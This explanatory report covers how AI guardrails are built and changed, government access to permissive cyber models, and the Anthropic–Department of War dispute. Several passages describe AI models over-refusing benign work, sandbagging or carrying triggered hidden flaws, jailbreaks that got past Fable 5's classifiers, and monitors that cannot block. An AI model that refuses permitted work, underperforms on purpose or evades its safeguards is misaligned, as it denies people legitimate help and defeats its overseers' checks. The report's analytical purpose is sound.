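# Whether AI guardrails could be weakened for a government client, and how anyone would know

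## What are a model's guardrails, and who can change them?

Guardrails are the limits on what an AI model will do once its developer deploys it. They include training that makes the model refuse to write ransomware, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, an identity check that users must pass to access hacking tools, and a contract clause against mass surveillance. They matter most in fields like cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders.

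Governments fit badly into this scheme because armed forces and intelligence agencies lawfully do some of the things that guardrails exist to prevent. Developers therefore already supply some agencies with permissive versions of their models, which have some guardrails loosened or removed for approved users. One such arrangement broke down in early 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contractual ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, designated the company a supply chain risk. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the designation was unlawful.

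The dispute raises suspicions that a developer could secretly loosen a model's guardrails for a government, or secretly give that government a worse model. How feasible either would be depends on how the guardrails work, who controls each of them, and what evidence a change leaves.

### Guardrails inside the model

A large language model learns by predicting the text in an enormous collection, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The earliest guardrail is the choice of training text. If a developer removes most of the material on how to make pathogens more infectious, for example, the model will be worse at that subject no matter who asks.

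Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. In its system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of one new model, Anthropic (2026) mentions only methods "including deduplication and classification". It does not list any topics removed.

Fully changing this layer requires retraining the model, which usually takes months for a large one. Few clients would justify that expense, though extra training on the missing material could partly fill the gap for a single client. The evidence is in the developer's data records. Outsiders can see only a gap in the model's knowledge, which looks the same as a subject the model never learned well.

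Safety training teaches a model to decline or limit certain requests. Trainers show the model good answers and good refusals, or reward it for producing them, which changes its weights. The model then behaves this way wherever those weights are run. A developer can usually change this behavior in days or weeks, and can do so for a single client by training a second set of weights. Such variants already exist. Anthropic has outside testers examine versions with and without "harmlessness training", and US national security agencies use dedicated models called Claude Gov. The evidence of such a change is the second set of weights and the records of how it was made. A user who sees only the model's answers would notice, at most, that it refuses more or less often than before.

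### Guardrails around the model

Developers usually put their own text, called the system prompt, before a user's message. It gives the model directions on tone, topics and limits, and most users never see it. One employee can change it in minutes. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reverted it once people complained. A second unauthorised change followed in May. It dictated a response on a political topic and had bypassed xAI's code review, according to a company statement printed by VentureBeat. xAI then began publishing its prompts.

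Users caught the February change because xAI had left the prompt visible. That visibility offers limited protection, because a developer can also add instructions during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when an automated check detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the company's systems can add text to the system prompt to steer the answer. A developer can therefore change the system prompt for one client or one message, and the only sure record is a log on the developer's servers.

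The automated check in that example is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. Rerouting usually means that a less capable model answers instead, which is called fallback. Much now depends on these classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it concerns biology.

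A developer can quickly make classifiers stricter or looser. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique and returned Fable 5 to service on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier caused more false alarms during routine coding. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic made both changes openly and for every user, but a developer can also set the classifiers differently for one account.

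The developer decides what the user sees when this happens, since the mechanism itself doesn't require an announcement. Claude's apps show a notice naming the model that took over, and programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rerouted suspicious requests from its GPT-5.3-Codex model to the weaker GPT-5.2. The switch appeared in request logs, but when OpenAI published *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of one program showed a message on screen. Anthropic replaced one unusual Fable 5 safeguard with ordinary fallback two days after launch.

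Account checks tie the other layers to an identity. Both companies run programmes that relax cyber guardrails for vetted security workers. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier of its *Cyber Verification Program* within two days. The client's administrator then assigns access to particular workspaces or staff roles, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time. At OpenAI, reduced refusals are off by default, and approved customers turn them on for individual requests. These changes are designed to apply to specific clients, and they leave an application, an approval and an account setting that the client and the developer can see but the public cannot. Identity checks also have gaps. The June export order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

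The outermost layer is the usage policy that every customer accepts, or a contract negotiated in its place. Lawyers can change it as fast as both sides agree. OpenAI reached a deal with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, and by 2 March the two had added language against domestic surveillance (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). Such a change leaves a signed document, which outsiders may never read. A contract also cannot by itself stop a customer from breaking it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit" which the company had no technical means of enforcing.

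That finding reflects where the model runs. OpenAI's agreement is for cloud deployment only, and the company runs and updates the classifiers itself. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. Anthropic also said the Pentagon can test the models before deployment. Under an arrangement like Anthropic's, the supplier cannot loosen the guardrails or damage the model after delivery, so a hidden change would have to be in the model on arrival or come with a later version.

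### One request through all the layers

Suppose an analyst at a defence agency finds an unknown program on a server and asks a model to take it apart and explain what it does.

On an ordinary public account, the usage policy allows the request, since the policy targets malicious hacking and this is defence against it. The system might add cautionary instructions because the request involves malware. The request also has to pass Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic lists "malware reverse engineering" among the benign uses they should let through, but puts malware debugging on the prohibited list. In practice the two overlap, since an analyst who asks why the program crashes in a test environment is, read literally, debugging malware. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it can widen or narrow. It warns on its help pages that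 malware analysis on the generally available models "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers".

Much tamer requests have triggered them. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked after asking Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options in git, a standard program for tracking changes to code. The message cited the usage policy and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment.

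If the analyst's request gets through, the model's safety training may still produce a refusal. The training data largely determine whether the model has learned the relevant file format. A classifier may then check the answer before it reaches the analyst.

A vetted account is less likely to be interrupted. Anthropic's lowest access tier and its OpenAI counterpart, Daybreak Blue, both cover malware analysis. Both companies warn that some blocks remain, and OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models at the Daybreak Blue tier.

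In the classifier step on Claude Gov, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The remaining guardrails are the model's training and the contract. If the agency had used OpenAI's classified service instead, OpenAI's own classifiers could still block an answer before it reached the analyst.

So whether a model refuses a request can depend on which version an agency has. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record suggesting that the agency suspected malice.

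### Four things "weakened for a state" can mean

When a developer loosens a model's guardrails for a client, it ordinarily does so openly, announcing that some customers get different limits even if the details stay private. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it read in December 2025, stated publicly that contracts with government customers might tailor the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers.

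Covert loosening means relaxing guardrails for one client while public statements imply that they still apply. It can be hard to distinguish from open loosening. On that same page, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, and wrote that its other prohibitions, including the one on malicious cyber operations, remained. Yet the court found that by January 2026 the policy for the Department of War's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could fairly answer that a lawful state operation is not "malicious", and that it had said contracts might differ. Still, someone who read only the public page would probably have guessed wrong about what the department was allowed to do.

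A state might also want the product that others use to have a hidden flaw or to secretly underperform. For example, the model might write subtly insecure code for foreign customers, or overlook one country's spyware. A trigger, which is a word, topic or user identity, could switch this behaviour on. Refusals and filters might look normal throughout.

Finally, a supplier could harm the government by making its copy of the model worse. The Department of War argued that it could not trust Anthropic "to ensure the integrity of its models", though it conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

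Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. For example, a leaked contract might prove that guardrails were covertly loosened but be irrelevant to whether the public model contains a flaw.

### Possible causes of one bad answer

Back to the analyst, who has now received a refusal, or a thin or wrong account of the suspicious program. Any of the following could be the cause:

- Principled refusal: an open refusal that follows a stated rule and applies alike to everyone the rule covers.
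- Over-refusal: refusal of a request that the developer's own rules would allow, such as a false alarm on malware reverse engineering.
- Strategic degradation: somebody who controls the model makes its answers worse on purpose, without saying so, to serve an aim of their own.
- Sandbagging: the model could do better and underperforms, whether somebody trained it to hold back or it does so of its own accord.
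- Lack of ability: the model does its best, and its best is not good enough.
- A fault in the service: an outage, a file cut short in upload, the wrong model version, or a setting that nobody switched on. At Anthropic, for most products, approval for the cyber programme has no effect until an administrator assigns it.

These overlap in places. If a developer secretly trains a model to fail at certain tasks, that is both strategic degradation and sandbagging. Fallback works like a partial refusal when it comes with a notice and follows a published rule, but it would count as strategic degradation if the developer hid it to serve its own aims.

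The outside analyst can run only black-box tests, which use just a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tests use the weights or the model's internal activity, which most customers of commercial models cannot access.

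## What do governments already get that the public does not?

In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers only, and restricted access to people who work in classified environments. According to Anthropic, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, working in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis.

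So at least one developer has openly loosened a guardrail for a state. The change may be narrow. An ordinary model might refuse to work with a document just because it is marked classified, which would make the model nearly useless to an analyst whose documents are all classified. Fixing that would not necessarily make it more likely to help with weapons or hacking. But Anthropic's announcement includes no refusal rates and no examples of requests that Claude Gov accepts and the public Claude declines, so outsiders can't tell how far the change goes. The company said that the models went through the same safety testing as its others, but it didn't say whether they got the same results.

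### Exceptions in the contract

Anthropic had begun loosening its terms for governments earlier, when Claude 3 was its current model family, by announcing "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for carefully selected agencies. Under the exceptions, an agency could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it, for example to fight human trafficking, to uncover secret attempts at influence or sabotage, or to warn of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Every other restriction stayed in force, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

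By December 2025 Anthropic had added domestic surveillance to the named prohibitions. The old and new lists both gave only examples of what remained prohibited, so the addition may have changed the emphasis more than the substance. But it shows that Anthropic had put this limit in writing before the Department of War demanded its removal in early 2026.

At that time Anthropic also published its criteria for choosing agencies. It would consider an agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, whether the model suited the task, and how far independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency. It would make exceptions only for models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on the company's scale for matching its precautions to a model's dangers.

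The current rules are vaguer. In its *Usage Policy*, as of 26 November 2026, Anthropic still reserves the right to "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards are enough to mitigate the potential harms. An earlier version has the same clause, word for word. The policy does not list any prohibitions that a government contract must keep, and it sets no limit on how capable the model may be. The public can learn from it that exceptions are possible, but not who has one or what it permits.

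This matters for intelligence agencies because the general rules prohibit much of what they do. For example, the policy forbids users to exploit vulnerabilities in a network "without authorization of the system owner", which an agency never has when it breaks into a foreign ministry's computers. An agency that uses Claude for such work within the rules must therefore have a tailored contract. The federal court found that the Department of War's partners had a policy permitting offensive cyber operations, which suggests that such contracts exist.

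### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a wider release. In June it launched two successors, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved users. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but with, in Anthropic's words, "the safeguards lifted in some areas".

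Anthropic removes different safeguards for approved users depending on their profession. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists, who would keep the cyber safeguards but lose the ones for biology and chemistry. Knowing that an agency has access to "Mythos" is therefore not enough to tell which guardrails are off.

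Fable 5 and Mythos are hard to tell apart in most work. At launch, Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and the company rated Fable's performance in those sessions as effectively equal to that of Mythos. The two differ mainly in the areas the classifiers cover. With the classifiers set to block, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's offensive hacking tests.

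Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions of November 2026. Its product pages, *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, list identical prices, so only vetting separates the two groups of customers. Mythos users have to pass through a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences.

Governments can apply to the cyber programme like anyone else. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, must name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. A company's in-house team must provide all of this and document its employer's security programme, so the published requirements are slightly lighter for governments. The US government has a bigger role at the top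 tier, where it helps decide who else gets the loosest version. Anthropic reviews every application at that tier "in collaboration with the US government".

At every tier, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its usage policy also still applies in full. These rules suit an organisation that tests its own defences, but they prohibit breaking into a foreign network. In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic wrote that its blocks on things like ransomware could not be adjusted "via self-serve application". That wording leaves open whether a client could negotiate an exception, but it is not evidence that anyone received one.

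The public has meanwhile gained some indirect use of Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic reasons that the main danger lies in direct access, which lets a malicious user keep steering the model. On that reasoning, a vetted agency's privilege is that it can ask Mythos whatever it likes within its tier.

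### OpenAI's permissive cyber models

OpenAI built a similar system and has been more forthcoming about what each level of access changes. It launched the system in February 2026 as a pilot for users who verify their identity (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI argued that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a defender or an attacker, and that restrictions meant for attackers had hindered honest work. Approved users still had to follow the usage policies, and OpenAI continued to prohibit data theft, creating malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

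By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) printed answers from each. When asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, the default GPT-5.5 declined and offered to write a version scanner or detection rules instead. The same model with Trusted Access wrote and documented the attack code. When the next request was to run the attack against a live server, the Trusted Access version declined too, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it on a local test service.

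OpenAI changed different guardrails at these two steps. Trusted Access reduced the number of refusals triggered by classifiers. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, the company changed the model's training. It described the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and said it did not intend a significant gain in skill. OpenAI has thus publicly described altering a model's learned refusals for chosen customers.

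Figures from August suggest that a model's training restricts it far more than the filters around it do. OpenAI had by then renamed the levels Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for users who need its special cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

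On these requests, nearly all the refusals came from the model's training, and removing the filters alone changed almost nothing. OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals and filled it with the most sensitive kind of request, so the figures don't represent a security team's ordinary work. A model can also complete a request and still give a poor answer. On another OpenAI test, which graded vulnerability reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the standard model, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

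The newest of these models is GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November 2026, describes it as trained to look for exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, while staying within the limits its user has set. Users again get access through Daybreak.

The main tiers at the two companies now look like this:

| Tier | Who can get it | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Vetted organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
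| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations; every verified US government entity | Vulnerability discovery, malware analysis, checking repairs |
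| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit validation, red teaming |

Most of this access is available to private security workers too. In April, OpenAI demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. Axios's *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones at the time. OpenAI has since given American governments preference. Under the policy in its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI will approve every verified federal, state, local or tribal body for Daybreak Blue, at half the commercial price. Daybreak Red still requires a separate request and costs the full price.

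OpenAI also has partnerships with the allied governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). These partnerships do not establish that every partner has the most permissive model.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The cases so far rest on what the developers have published, but the evidence about the most sensitive known customer comes mainly from anonymous sources. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks for the United States. It belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, yet in April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to around 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. One source said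 the NSA was among the unnamed ones.

Access inside the government was uneven. Two days later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps defend American networks, did not have Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. At that point, public reports showed that an agency known for offence was using the model while CISA, whose role is purely defensive, lacked access. CISA had lost capacity over the previous year under the Trump administration, but it was unclear whether this had slowed its efforts to get the model.

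In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA. According to TechSpot's account of that report, the engineers were guiding the agency's use of Mythos in offensive cyber operations and customising the model for specific applications. The newspaper had been told that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

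Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, adds that the arrangement depended on an explicit exception to the Pentagon's ban on the company. He also reports that a person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that building a good attack is the best way to build a good defence, and that adversaries will build such tools anyway. Paganini accepts this argument up to a point, but objects that Anthropic thought the model too risky for an ordinary security researcher, yet supplied it to a spy agency without public disclosure and without any confirmed legal framework or congressional oversight.

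It is unclear whether the engineers had any part in live hacking operations, or whether the NSA had used Mythos in an active campaign. "Customise" could mean anything from writing instructions and connecting the model to the agency's tools to training new weights. Neither account of the newspaper's report says the engineers loosened a guardrail. They may not have needed to, since Glasswing partners already had a model without the usual cyber blocks.

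Some of this access ended later that month. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, the NSA told some analysts that they would lose access to Mythos, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A second source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Both sources were anonymous.

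According to Senator Mark Warner, the NSA's director had said that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist's defence editor later wrote that a US official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. The official added that the red teams had lost the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The best-described use of Mythos at the NSA is therefore defensive, while reports of offensive use come from the Financial Times's sources.

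Anthropic has since restored access to Mythos 5 for what it calls "a set of US organizations", with the government's approval. Its product page does not identify them.

### Versions for government testers

Governments also receive unusual versions of models for testing. To measure how well a model can hack, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic therefore lets outside testers examine versions without harmlessness training. OpenAI announced that it had likewise given its permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

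The British institute's results on Mythos Preview suggest what a model could do without guardrails. According to Paganini, it solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no earlier model could complete, and it was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With Fable 5, the institute attacked the safeguards themselves. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the institute had made progress, in a brief initial window, towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across many different requests.

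Intelligence agencies can get access to a restricted model through a body that tests it. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute.

### No confirmed case of covert loosening

Neither the companies' documents nor the reports about the NSA contain a confirmed case of guardrails being covertly loosened. The NSA arrangement was secret until journalists found out about it, but that doesn't show that the guardrails were secretly changed. To prove that, someone would have to show which limits the agency's version lacked and that Anthropic's public statements implied those limits still applied.

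The second part would be hard to prove, because Anthropic's public notice that government contracts may differ is general enough to cover almost any exception the company made.

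## Can a state force a supplier to loosen guardrails, and could a supplier sabotage the state?

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic decided which exceptions to its usage restrictions government customers would get. Then, during discussions about a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Department of War told the company to replace every restriction with a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the supplier cannot restrict any use the law permits.

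Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on two. According to an August 2026 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets on its own, or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. The company objected to surveillance partly because it believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so it had little reason to accept the law as the only limit.

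The department also had a serious argument that elected officials and their appointees, rather than a software supplier, answer for how a country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. No commander would want to depend on that call. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

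On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats rested on conflicting premises, that Claude was too dangerous to use and that it was too important to do without.

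Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

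### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in one and has so far lost in the other.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked three measures while the case went on: the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252, a defence procurement statute. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

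Congress had assigned challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to pause the designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. So contractors still could not use Claude on defence contracts, even though Anthropic had won an initial ruling in California.

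Two of the three appeals court judges appeared sceptical of Anthropic at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

The government had a harder time in California on 30 July, at the hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that Parloff (2026) covered live. According to Lin's later order, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

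On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused Section 3252. She read the statute as targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

She also found the process suspicious. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead and finished one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department had not previously identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic, even during an 18-month vetting process that ended in a Top Secret facility clearance.

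After the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 act was still in force.

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, citing the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude and a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

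The two laws differ enough to explain part of the split. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. A company that trains its own product to decline certain tasks is hardly an adversary, but it arguably manipulates the product. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, and that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

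On free speech, the courts interpreted the same events differently. Lin stressed that the two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the threats began only after the dispute reached the news. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opposite reading. The court said that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the department still gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025, and that Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed.

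The timing cannot show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or its criticism, because the company's final refusal of the contract term and its most prominent public criticism were in the same statement, published on 26 February. Lin's stronger evidence is the language of the announcements, in which Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The appeals court answered that, despite the insults, his post was about access to the models.

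Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not authorise the designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

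### Terms of use and trained refusals

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, not trained refusals, so the dispute over them is weak evidence about safety training. A customer can object to a clause even if the model has never refused a request. Anthropic said, and the government did not dispute, that outside the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

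The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, however, wrote that restrictions encoded in Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". If so, guardrails inside or around the model have obstructed some official work. But the incident that the government's lawyers kept raising in California, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial Claude, so it is very weak evidence about Claude Gov, the version the military used.

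The appeals judges also described training relevant to the disputed subjects. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained that the company trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might hesitate over a surveillance task even if the contract allowed it, though there is no public evidence that Claude Gov did so. The demanded "all lawful uses" clause changes what the customer may ask for, but not how the model behaves. A department that met trained refusals would need more from its supplier, such as the kind of retraining OpenAI did for its permissive cyber models.

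### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made its deal with the department on the day of Hegseth's deadline. His January order required "any lawful use" wording in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted that wording. But days later the two sides added language against domestic surveillance, one of the subjects on which the department had just broken with Anthropic. How much that language restrains the department depends on whether it forbids anything the law allows. If it only repeats existing law, it would not have met Anthropic's objection.

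The bigger difference lies in who controls the safeguards. OpenAI runs its own classifiers from the cloud, while Anthropic handed over a model and a list of forbidden uses:

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed uses | Contract bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract language against domestic surveillance |
| Who runs the classifiers | A monitor on the government's side records risk scores and cannot block anything | OpenAI |
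| What the supplier can change after delivery | Nothing in the deployed model | The classifiers |

So the department let OpenAI have a degree of technical control that Anthropic did not have. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior during a military operation. The department could coherently reply that it trusts OpenAI, but its worry would then be about Anthropic as a company and have little to do with the technology.

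Amodei thought much less of OpenAI's safeguards. In an internal memo published by The Information, he called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" and described much of the two parties' messaging as "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing his own deal, so his verdict calls for some caution. Still, he argued that a classifier may be unable to tell from a single request to summarise phone records whether the people involved are American or whether a thousand similar requests came before it.

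The terms that other suppliers accepted are less clear. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto. Lin's order doesn't describe their contracts or identify who controls their safeguards. A supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause may still keep strict filters, or may give the department full control of its safeguards.

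### What the state used and what it only threatened

The government tried or threatened nearly every means of pressure it had, most of them in public and within a few days:

| Means of pressure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Purchasing rule requiring "any lawful use" | Used since 9 January 2026 |
| Presidential ban on all federal use | Used; the California court blocked it in March and ruled against it in August |
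| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Announced; the government later conceded that it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Used; the California court found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Used; the appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Used in June, over a different problem |
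| Defense Production Act | Threatened only |
| "Major civil and criminal consequences" | Threatened by the President if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out |

The government's ordinary purchasing power may have done the most to loosen Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions during the negotiations, before it received any designation. It might have given up some of them anyway, since it had already tailored its terms for the military. But a supplier that wants to keep a large customer has a reason to loosen its terms, and no court has questioned the government's right to choose its suppliers.

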